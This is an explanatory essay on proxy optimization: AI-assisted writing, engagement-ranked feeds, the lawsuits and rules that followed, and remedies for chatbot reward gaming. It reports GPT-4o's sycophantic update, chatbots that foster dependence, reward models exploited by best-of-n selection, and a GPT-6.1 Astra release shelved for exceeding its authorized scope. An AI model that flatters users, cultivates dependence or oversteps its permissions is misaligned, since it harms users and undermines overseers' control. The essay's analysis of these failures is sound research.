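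The researchers then compared the complexity of each paper's writing with whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. An editor who had learned to treat sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work would now be misled by it. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

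Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. Alternatively, reviewers may mark down prose that sounds AI-written regardless of the quality of the science, or authors with weaker results may rely on AI more. Publication by June 2024 is also a crude measure of quality, since the papers were at most 18 months old by then.

The productivity figures have a similar weakness, since authors may start using AI just as they enter a productive period. The study does not identify causes, and its detector misses people who heavily edit AI-written text. The study also predates the stronger models researchers have used since, so the effects today could be larger or quite different.

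The paper also found that authors who used AI were about 12% more likely to cite books, and that they cited slightly newer work that was no more famous than what others cited. Easier writing and searching can therefore make prose a less useful sign of a paper's quality while improving some of what goes into the paper.

Scientific metrics had problems long before AI. In *Proxy failure in academia*, a commentary on the work of John and colleagues, Watve (2024) argues that several groups benefit from bad metrics. Authors want to publish in prestigious journals, journals gain prestige from citations, and institutions avoid having to read a candidate's work. Authors may even agree to cite a reviewer's papers in return for acceptance. Watve's argument isn't about AI, but it helps explain why universities might keep counting papers after papers become much easier to write.

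### When software does the judging

When applications take little effort to write, people send more of them and each one is less informative, even if a person reads them all. If software reads them, applicants can also exploit that software's flaws. Search engines have faced this problem for years. Standard examples in Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* include website owners who adjust their pages to rise in Google's rankings and sellers who pay for fake reviews on Amazon.

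Language models make it easier to game human metrics. Suppose an employer scores cover letters with a model that applicants can also use. An applicant generates 100 letters, scores them all and sends the best. If the scores are normally distributed, the best letter will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average of the 100. The best-of-n calculations for chatbot answers split such a gain between quality and error. Here the whole gain is error as a measure of ability, because the applicant's ability is the same whichever letter they send. Developers who try many private versions of a model on a leaderboard exploit luck in the same way.

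The model that writes the letters needs no information about the scoring model, because the applicant does the optimizing by generating several letters and keeping the best. If the applicant instead asks an AI agent to keep revising until the score stops rising, the agent does the searching, still toward the applicant's goal.

Galdin and Silbert's ratings show that an automated judge could go badly wrong even without a deliberate attack. Proposals from the website's writing tool averaged 11.9 on their scale, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Many scored between 12 and 18, a range previously associated with much higher hiring rates. The researchers used the ratings only for their study, but a company that had trained a filter on the old data would have ranked these proposals highest just as the ratings stopped predicting good work.

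### What employers and institutions can do instead

Employers on Freelancer.com responded by paying more attention to work history. Cui and colleagues found that the link between a freelancer's reputation score and getting a reply grew 22% stronger after the tool's launch, though reputation did not become a better predictor of who got the job. Work history is much harder to fake than a letter, but about 84% of the freelancers who applied in the later part of Galdin and Silbert's data had never won a job on the site. In their model, characteristics that employers can observe, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Reputation therefore gives employers some protection but does little to help talented newcomers.

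The same could happen in science. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers may rely more on an author's pedigree and institution as prose becomes less informative, which would undo some of the benefit AI brings to outsiders.

Another response is to ban AI where people have to prove their own ability. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a finding that screening became 4 to 9% less accurate when applicants had access to ChatGPT, and suggests that tests without AI could make signals of ability useful again. It also reports that after Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned AI-generated content, answers became longer and showed more signs of expertise, but fewer people took part.

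An institution can also keep a metric but commit to giving it less weight than the data seem to justify. People then game it less, and the metric becomes more accurate. In the example with m = 10, the weight that minimizes error is about 0.16, while the decision-maker would otherwise settle on 0.2. With the lower weight, natural actions account for 28% of the variation in scores instead of 20%, although the average squared error falls by only about 4%. Frankel and Kartik note that a single bank or college would struggle to do this in a competitive market, because it would be ignoring useful information that its rivals use. A regulator or an agreement between institutions might have to set the lower weight.

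Qian and Yu propose two tracks. The employer hires applicants with very good records directly, without asking for a letter, and lets some of the remaining applicants compete through a demanding written application. When skill at manipulation varies widely, few people are hired through the second track, but under further assumptions the system captures nearly all the benefit that written applications can still provide. It also spares the first group some pointless work. An employer that cares only about the quality of its hires has little reason to drop a useless requirement, since the applicants do the extra work. Qian and Yu show that in some cases the burden of this work can approach the whole value of the job to the applicants.

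AI can make both gaming and checking easier. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to rate about 1.6 million proposals, far more than people could have read. In a small test, its ratings differed from a human rater's no more than two human raters' differed from each other. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that similar systems could check a paper's methods and claims for reviewers, though they are unsure how well this would work.

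Faster checking helps most when the software checks something that applicants can't easily improve with AI. Rating letters more quickly is of little use once weak candidates can write good ones. Grading a supervised test more quickly is more useful, because a weak candidate can't pass it by spending another hour with a chatbot. If a person needs half an hour to grade each test, grading all 100 candidates in the letter example takes 50 hours. If software cuts that to three minutes each, the total falls to five hours, and the employer may no longer need letters. Galdin and Silbert also suggest short trial contracts, which let an employer see the work itself.

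A trial contract works because the employer can soon judge whether the job went well. Watve argues that universities and funders have no equivalent. A firm can check its internal metrics against profit, but there is no agreed measure of scientific progress to check paper counts against, so people can mistake the number of papers for progress.

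## Do harms from proxy optimization correct themselves?

When optimizing a proxy gives an absurd result, people can notice and stop. George Dantzig, the mathematician who devised the simplex method, did this with a diet. The method is an algorithm that finds the best mix of quantities within given limits. In the early 1950s, his doctor told him to lose weight, and he let a computer choose his meals.

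In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recalls wanting to feel as full as possible on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. His proxy for fullness was the weight of a food minus the weight of its water. The first menu was plausible except for 500 gallons of vinegar, which his data wrongly listed as containing no water.

Dantzig struck vinegar off the list of foods, and the computer's next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and spat it out. The official nutritional requirements set no limit on salt because, his doctor said, most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, and the next menu included two pounds of bran. When he capped the bran, the next menu had two pounds of molasses instead. His wife Anne then put him on a diet she devised, based partly on the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

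Nobody came to harm, and an optimist can argue that new methods usually turn out this way. People try them on everything, find out where they fail, and stop using them there. People didn't forget about love or justice when computers arrived, even though nobody could write either as an equation.

But the proxy was still flawed after Dantzig removed the vinegar. Each cap moved the excess to another food, and the menus grew less ridiculous. A later menu might have looked normal but lacked some nutrient missing from his tables, and he could have eaten it for months before falling ill. Dantzig could also review the computer's suggestions before following them, whereas a social media feed or a chatbot reaches millions of people without anyone reviewing its output first.

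### What correction needs

Dantzig's mistakes were easy to correct for four reasons:

- He could see that something was wrong.
- He could trace the problem to his formula or his data.
- He found out within a day.
- He had both the power to change the program and a strong motive to do so, since he was the one who had to eat the food.

Large harms can fail the first condition if they are thinly spread. Suppose a feed raises the share of teenagers with depression from 10% to 10.5%. Among 20 million teenage users, that is 100,000 extra cases, but no family can tell whether the feed caused their child's depression. An experiment would need roughly 58,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A big platform could easily run one that size, but outside researchers would struggle to.

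| Case | Could people see the harm? | Could they trace it to the proxy? | Who could act? | Time to a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dantzig's bouillon | Yes, by taste | Yes, to a missing limit on salt | Dantzig, who had to drink it | Less than a day |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes, in ordinary conversations | Largely, to a recent update | OpenAI, which could restore the old version | About four days |
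| Teenagers' compulsive use of social media | Partly, though the best data belonged to the companies | Companies dispute it | Companies that earn money from use, or slower courts and legislatures | About five years from press reports to a binding judgment |

OpenAI could act quickly because the update was recent and the previous version still existed, although some users' troubling conversations had begun before it.

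Correction took much longer for social media. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026) traces the states' case against Meta back to 2021, when The Wall Street Journal reported that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health. The states sued in 2023 and obtained a judgment in August 2026, when someone who was 13 at the time of the reports was 17 or 18.

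The company had information that parents lacked. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), a jury saw an internal document about attracting children as "tweens" to succeed with teenagers. According to another document, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although the minimum age was 13. The company might have recognized a problem from these figures, but they also measured its commercial success.

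### Facebook's 2018 correction

A company that tries to correct a bad proxy may replace it with another bad one. In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over passive viewing. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result, which was a real concession because time spent had been one of the industry's main measures of success.

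Facebook still needed a number to optimize. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021) described the scoring system, citing internal documents. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, so a post that drew two substantial, furious comments outscored one that 50 people liked. Comments may well be a better sign of a meaningful exchange than viewing time, but people also comment when they are angry.

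Publishers and political parties adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Such adaptation is the adversarial variant of the Goodhart effect. Facebook's own researchers warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage, and the company made some of the changes they proposed. But the Journal reported that Zuckerberg resisted extending one of them widely if it would noticeably reduce interactions. Facebook disputed the broader charge, saying a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. The internal evidence isn't enough to determine how much of the anger the formula caused.

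The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) reported that Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall. The correction therefore did the company little harm, but it still came about three years after Facebook began giving emoji reactions extra weight.

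### Why users may not leave

If a product makes people worse off, they could stop using it, and the company would lose money. This correction works badly if people find it hard to use a product less when they want to. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this in an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users (*Digital Addiction*, 2022). For three weeks, they offered one group $2.50 for each hour its members cut from their use of social media and a few similar apps. Another group received no money, but could set daily limits on their own future use.

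The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day. After they stopped, the paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. This suggests that use is partly habit. The option to set limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People with no self-control problem would have had little reason to restrict themselves. Using an economic model fitted to these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

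That leaves more than two thirds of use unexplained by such problems, and the 31% figure depends on the model. But even the experiment's direct results count against companies treating time spent as a measure of what people want. They also suggest that users can correct part of the problem themselves if they have a good tool.

Others may stay because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks. They then asked how the students would value a deactivation that included most other students at their university.

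| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone, including themselves, to quit | $28 | $10 |

The researchers used real payments to encourage honest answers. Someone who quits alone misses jokes, news and invitations, but would miss few of them if their friends quit too. A student can therefore be right to use TikTok every day while wishing it did not exist. The market offers students only the choice in the first row, and that row looks like strong evidence that they benefit from the apps.

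Students at American universities may be unusual in how much their social lives depend on these apps. Four weeks without TikTok is also very different from a world without it, where another app might take its place. Still, the averages show that low customer losses are poor evidence that users are glad the product exists.

### The first trials and settlements

Courts have begun to act where users have not. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had used their platforms since childhood. The jurors assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). The companies denied that their platforms had caused her problems. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, 2026, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction'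 Verdict*).

The damages were $6 million. Meta's share, $4.2 million, is about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. But if each of the more than 1,500 similar cases ended in the same award, the total would be about $9 billion. Since the verdict, companies have settled several of the cases chosen as early tests, including one brought by a school district (Hindustan Times, *Meta reaches settlement in Mississippi teen's social media addiction lawsuit*). In October, Meta settled with two teenagers around the start of a second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). Settlements compensate people sooner, but they mean that few juries have weighed the evidence that these designs cause illness.

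The largest settlement so far resolved the states' case against Meta. The judgment took effect on August 27 and covers 51 states and territories (PPC Land, 2026). Meta admits no wrongdoing. Unless a parent lifts the restrictions, it must limit users under 18 to two hours of scrolling a day across Facebook and Instagram, and block them between midnight and 6 a.m. It will pay up to $17.2 billion over ten years, or less than 1% of its 2025 revenue each year.

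About $5 billion of that depends on Meta's rivals. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept similar restrictions, Meta's limits tighten to an hour a day per app and a night block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. For Meta to pay the extra money, the most profitable rivals must also make comparable payments. Meta (2026) argues that restraint by one company won't work because "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". These conditions address a problem like that of Critch's company boards, each of which would keep its checks only if the others did. By December, TikTok and YouTube had declined to commit to the same terms.

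The arrangement also gives a state that expects the conditional payment a reason to prefer terms that other companies will accept over terms that would protect teenagers better. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) calls the payment a bounty for imposing rules on a company's competitors, and reports finding no precedent for it. TikTok's September settlement with Alabama works similarly. The state received $116.2 million and will get another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok.

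In New Mexico's separate case, a judge in August ordered Meta to pay $567 million and to limit accounts of people under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. The state's attorney general called the multistate settlement weaker than his own state's result, according to Fortune (2026). Other cases continue, including one that Rhode Island filed on November 23, which alleges that TikTok designed its app to drive compulsive use by children (The National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #518*).

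### Rules for feeds and chatbots

The EU has targeted product design for all users, not just minors. Its Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the law, partly because endless new videos can put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It reached a similar finding on Facebook and Instagram in July. In November, it added that TikTok's recommendations can draw users into harmful "rabbit holes" and that the company should redesign its main feed (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). TikTok rejects the findings.

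None of these findings is final, so they have not yet forced any company to change its product. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, which for Meta would be about $12 billion. Eunews (2026) reports that 52 members of the European Parliament complained that American courts had moved faster. A Commission spokesperson replied that the American case had taken three years, while the Commission had reached its preliminary conclusions in two.

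California's Assembly Bill 1709 goes further for children under 16, barring platforms from giving them autoplay or feeds that use personal data to choose posts. Google, Meta and TikTok sued on November 4, arguing that the law violates free speech. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* reports that no court had ruled by November 6.

Chatbots have drawn lawsuits and new laws more quickly. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with one of its chatbots, died by suicide. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors in November 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle her case and several others. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that it had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility.

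California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, followed in October 2025. An early version would have banned operators from using unpredictable rewards to encourage engagement, but lawmakers removed that provision. The final law deals mainly with disclosure and crises, so a company may still tune a companion chatbot to maximize use. China's draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025, addressed design goals more directly. They barred services designed to replace social contact or create dependence, and required companies to intervene when users showed signs of addiction.

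| Measure | What it requires | When it applies | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's multistate settlement | Default time limits and night blocks for under-18s, hidden like counts, an optional chronological feed | Feed option and reminders from December 2026, most other changes in 2027 | None yet for the time limits |
| TikTok's settlement with Alabama | A two-hour daily limit for teenagers, pauses after 15 minutes and stricter age checks | Agreed in September 2026 | Too early to judge |
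| EU Digital Services Act cases | Possible redesign of feeds, autoplay and notifications | No final decision | No binding changes so far |
| California AB 1709 | No personalized feeds or autoplay for under-16s | January 1, 2027, unless a court blocks it | Not yet in force |
| California SB 243 | Disclosure that a companion chatbot is AI, a protocol for suicidal users, and break reminders for known minors every three hours | January 1, 2026 | Annual reports to the state begin in July 2027 |
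| China's rules on human-like AI | As drafted, reminders after two hours of continuous use, help in a crisis, and a guardian's consent for minors to use emotional companions | July 2026 | Too early to judge |

The dates for Meta come from Infobae's *Instagram dejará que los adolescentes desactiven el algoritmo* (2026), and the Alabama terms come from CNA's *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims* (2026). Apart from parts of SB 243 and the EU cases, these measures mostly protect minors, so they do little for adults with the self-control problems that Allcott and colleagues measured.

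### Can regulation fix on a bad proxy too?

A regulator also needs something to measure, and it may choose badly. The Meta settlement measures use in minutes, but ten minutes of videos about extreme dieting could do more harm than two hours of messages from friends. One of the settlement's separate rules on content requires Meta to have processes designed to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful posts in English or Spanish within six hours, but this target rewards fast decisions whether or not they are right.

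Limits can also move the problem elsewhere, as Dantzig's caps did. Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours, so a teenager who has used up the allowance on short clips can still watch a 25-minute video. PPC Land notes that this gives Meta a reason to steer teenagers towards longer videos. The negotiators anticipated some of this, so compilations of short clips don't qualify for the exemption, and Meta may not suggest a long video when someone reaches the limit. But if the teenager spends the next 40 minutes on TikTok instead, the time recorded on Meta's apps falls by 40 minutes while total screen time stays the same.

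Chronological feeds have a similar weakness, because putting the newest posts first rewards accounts that post often. In the experiments by Guess and colleagues, people moved to chronological feeds spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram but saw more political and untrustworthy content. Whether that is an improvement depends on which outcomes a regulator cares about.

These are good reasons to write rules carefully, but not to leave engagement as the only measure. In Neth's model of happiness and beauty, setting a minimum for the neglected feature limited the damage from maximizing the other one, even though nobody had improved the proxy. A night block works in much the same way. It keeps teenagers off Meta's feeds between midnight and 6 a.m., when most of them should be asleep, and nobody has to measure wellbeing. A crude limit like this can do some good, as long as teenagers don't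 just switch to another app.

To find out, someone has to measure sleep and mood as well as compliance. The settlement pays for an independent auditor to check whether Meta carries out the terms, though the auditor will also receive data on how well the pauses work. Meta also announced a research foundation to study teenagers' wellbeing with data from consenting users, but PPC Land found no mention of it in the signed agreement. Researchers could still learn something by comparing teenagers in the states that settled with those in Florida, which did not settle, before and after the limits begin in 2027.

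## Which remedies reduce proxy-driven harm from AI products?

A time limit caps the damage from a badly chosen score, but the company keeps optimizing for that score. Other remedies change the optimization. A company can choose a better score, optimize less strongly for it, or test its product on a measure it did not optimize for. Customers, regulators and rivals can also change what is profitable for the company.

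### Better objectives for feeds

A platform can keep engagement ranking and still reduce one of its harms by moving a particular kind of post further down. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested this on X without the company's help. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that sent each feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence. Posts expressing at least four counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what people saw.

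For a week, the extension pushed these posts down one group's feeds, which cut exposure to them by 91%. Afterwards, the group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more hostile posts became 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, although a survey after the experiment found no significant change in emotions. The version published in *Science* in 2025, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reports no detectable difference between the parties.

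Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but their experiment was too small to rule one out. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. A drop of that size, about a sixth, would matter to a platform if it were real.

A week is also too short to show whether the change lasts. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the effects might fade or build up over time. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 US election. It compared five new rankings with the platforms' own.

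Some of these rankings used *bridging*, which favours posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. Suppose 95% of one party and 25% of the other like post A, while 55% of each party like post B. A ranking by total likes puts post A first because its average is higher (60% against 55%). A ranking by approval in whichever party likes the post less puts post B first (55% against 25%).

Averaged over all five rankings, hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, roughly a move from the 50th to the 49th percentile. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues tested ten outcomes. If the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one result this strong. Piccardi and colleagues found a similar result, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

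The effects on use were mixed. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. So a company can't assume that its current ranking maximizes attention, or that every improvement will drive users away.

Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of two rankings, one that added news and one that added posts challenging political stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant drop in reported experience. None of the five rankings had a detectable effect on wellbeing, so a feed that makes people less partisan may not help someone who uses it compulsively.

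These rankings rely on proxies too. One of them used a language model to predict which posts average Republicans and Democrats would both find valuable, and writers could learn to produce posts that the model rates highly. In the lecture *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Budak (2026) discusses the project's reliance on toxicity scores and the difficulty of constructing outcomes to measure.

Platforms can also adjust their own engagement ranking. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said publicly in August 2026 that predicted replies had been the main reason people saw ragebait. According to 404 Media (2026), he said that giving predicted replies 15 times as much weight on friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. That would be a cut of about 90%, similar to the drop in hostile posts produced by Piccardi and colleagues' extension, but the evidence is a former executive's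 account of a product he ran.

### Better objectives for chatbots

Chatbot companies usually ask people to choose the better of two replies within a single session. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that these choices favour agreement and reassurance, even when someone would benefit more from an uncomfortable answer. An alternative is to train models on how people are doing weeks later.

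*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month-long trial, compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user with chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more, but this benefit shrank from session to session. Over the month, they brought no benefit on measures of loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. A company that trained on mood at the end of each chat would have chosen the relationship-seeking version.

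Long-run outcomes are hard to collect, though. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes work on Ash, a mental health chatbot whose developers wanted to know whether users' symptoms improved. Questionnaires are a burden and many people drop out, so the developers optimized for return visits instead, along with other signals meant to stop the chatbot from raising returns in harmful ways. They tested the result on simulated users, so nobody yet knows whether it helps patients. Return visits are an especially doubtful proxy for a mental health chatbot, because someone who recovers may have no reason to come back.

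A company could survey a random sample of users over several months and check whether the proxy it trains on still predicts their wellbeing. If it doesn't, the company can stop training on it before millions of people feel the effects. Dropouts would bias the sample, especially if the users doing worst are the most likely to stop answering.

### Weaker selection

When a company can't find a better score, it can optimize the one it has less aggressively, most simply by stopping early. Neth suggests optimizing a proxy only until things seem to be getting worse, then building a better proxy and starting again. This requires a rough sense of progress toward the true goal, but not an exact measurement. OpenAI had a warning of this kind before it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, when expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Stopping early can still fail if the harm begins immediately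 or takes years to appear, or if nobody has the authority to stop.

A company that uses best-of-n selection has to choose n, the number of candidate answers. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show how to do this in *Whether or Where?*. They sort a model's answers by proxy score and examine the average quality of the answers at each point in the ranking. As n grows, the selected answer increasingly comes from the very top of the ranking. With 64 candidates, it comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, so a flaw in the proxy confined to that 1% can spoil the result even if the proxy ranks most answers well.

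Suppose answers in the lower half of the scorer's ranking are correct 40% of the time, and answers between the lower half and the top 2% are correct 70% of the time. The top 2% are mostly answers that the scorer overrates, and only 10% of them are correct. The chance that the highest-ranked of n randomly sampled answers is correct is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.5ⁿ.

| Candidates (n) | Chance that the winner is correct |
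|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 32 | 41% |
| 64 | 26% |

The best budget is four candidates. Picking from 32 is worse than taking one answer at random.

Gui and colleagues looked for this pattern in 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers to each question. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the answers ranked in the top eighth by the reward model were worse than average. One reward model gave the best results when choosing between only two candidates. With another, Starling-7B, choosing among 32 programs gave a correct one less often than picking at random, by 16.5 percentage points. Kwa and colleagues had found that a Starling reward model's errors looked mostly light-tailed, so a reassuring distribution of scores is not enough when errors depend on quality.

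The researchers then used half the data to choose a cap on n and the other half to test it. Compared with always using 32 candidates, the caps raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations, but by less than one point across all 65. A cap adds little expense and can save computing power. However, the company needs a set of answers known to be right or wrong, which is easy to get for code but hard for marriage advice. The company also can't use this method to assess values of n larger than the number of answers tested.

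### Several scorers, or a random choice

Another approach is to score each answer with an *ensemble*, a group of reward models. Suppose three models give a flattering answer scores of 9, 9 and 3, and a frank answer scores of 7, 6 and 7. The flattering answer has the higher average, 7 against 6.7, but a pessimistic rule that counts only the lowest score picks the frank answer, 6 against 3. The pessimistic rule works because an answer that exploits a mistake in one model often fails to exploit mistakes in the others.

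Ensembles take more computing power to run, and the pessimistic rule may reject an excellent but unusual answer. Ensembles also fail when all the models make the same mistake. For example, three models trained on the same thumbs-up clicks may all score flattery highly. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduced this kind of gaming but did not eliminate it. Neth argues that any set of proxies can have the same problem, since all of them can omit something that nobody knows how to measure.

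In 2016, the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilization*, in which a system picks at random from, say, the top-scoring tenth of answers instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Any kind of answer then becomes at most ten times as common as it was before selection. More generally, picking from the top fraction q limits the expected harm to 1/q times that of ordinary answers.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a bug and gets a perfect score, but is no better than average. The rest have normally distributed quality and error, as in the earlier best-of-n example, so average quality is 0.

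| Method | Chance of picking an exploit | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 1% | 1.23 |

Without the bug, the best of 1,000 would have an average quality of 2.3, nearly twice what quantilization achieves. A company that uses quantilization therefore gives up a lot of quality for protection it may not need.

Quantilization protects best against rare disasters. It does little to reduce flattery because flattery is already common. If a fifth of ordinary answers flatter the user and these answers score highest, every answer in the top tenth will be flattering. The protection also weakens when a system makes many choices in a row, because each choice can multiply the risk by up to ten.

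### What strong incentives do to staff

The people who choose the scores, caps and ensembles also respond to incentives. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom model a worker who divides effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of the results. The worker will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and at that level doesn't mind how it is divided.

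Suppose a product team works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. Its manager asks it to spend 20 hours on increasing use, which the company can measure, and 20 on protecting users, which it can't. If the value of the work is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other, it is 20 × 20 = 400. The company then offers a bonus for increased use. If both tasks are equally tiring, the team spends all its time on increasing use. Even if it now works 45 hours, the value falls to 45 × 0 = 0.

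In this example a smaller bonus doesn't help, because any bonus makes the measured task pay better. The company would do best to pay a fixed salary, even though it could measure half the work perfectly. The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. If protecting users also increased usage, a bonus for usage could encourage both.

Holmström and Milgrom also show that an employer can benefit from splitting up jobs so that some people do the measurable work under strong incentives and others do the rest without them. An AI company can apply this by giving responsibility for a model's behaviour to people whose pay and promotion don't depend on growth. They also need authority. OpenAI had a team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, but according to the New York Times investigation, good A/B test results outweighed its concerns about the GPT-4o update.

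### Tests that can stop a launch

A behavioural test is most informative while nobody has trained or selected the model to pass it. Companies can protect a test by keeping the questions private, replacing them regularly, or reserving some for a single final check. These measures cost money, because someone has to write new questions and confirm they are as hard as the old ones. They also make results harder to compare over time.

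Even when test questions are private, a company that can keep retesting may eventually get a pass by luck. Suppose a sycophantic model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the company makes a small change after every failure and retests with new questions, but the model remains sycophantic, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing within 20 attempts. The company can use a longer test, limit the number of attempts, or require staff to explain what they fixed before retesting.

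After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on checks, and let some users try new models early and give feedback.

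Some evidence suggests that these changes had an effect. In the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5 scored 0.052 on a test of sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). However, OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and a model can improve on such a test while still encouraging people in ways the test doesn't cover.

OpenAI also showed that it can hold back a product because of its behaviour when it shelved the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed to stay within its authorized scope. But that failure risked another security incident. Blocking a model for flattering users, even though they like it, would be a harder test of the promise. The "Code Orange" over GPT-5's weak emotional connection with users suggests that the company remained under pressure to please them.

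### Subscriptions, audits and user controls

A company that sells advertising earns more when people use its product for longer, while one that sells subscriptions earns the same each month regardless of use. For a chatbot, every extra hour also adds computing costs. If an hour costs 10 cents to provide and brings in 25 cents from ads, the advertising company gains 15 cents from each extra hour, while a company charging a flat $20 a month loses 10 cents.

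| | 20 hours a month | 60 hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit from ads | $3 | $9 |
| Monthly profit from a subscription | $18 | $14 |
| Subscription profit over a customer's lifetime, if heavy users cancel half as often | $180 | $280 |

The last row assumes that 10% of light users and 5% of heavy users cancel each month, so light users stay for an average of 10 months and heavy users for 20. Subscriptions remove the reward for extra hours of use but can leave a strong reward for attachment. OpenAI was selling subscriptions when it set its target of 5% more daily users. Charging everyone would also exclude people who can't pay, and some of them would move to a free product with ads.

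Independent audits can show the public how a product affects people, which gives companies a reason to care about more than how much people use it. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP, points out that such experiments usually need the platform's cooperation, which is rare. Browser extensions let researchers run them without it. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks journalists and public authorities could use the same method.

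The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) put the cost of testing one ranking with a browser extension at about $50,000, which a public body can afford. But extensions don't work inside mobile apps, where most people use social media, and they show an auditor only what appears on the screen. To learn which signals a company trains on, an auditor needs access to the company's internal systems.

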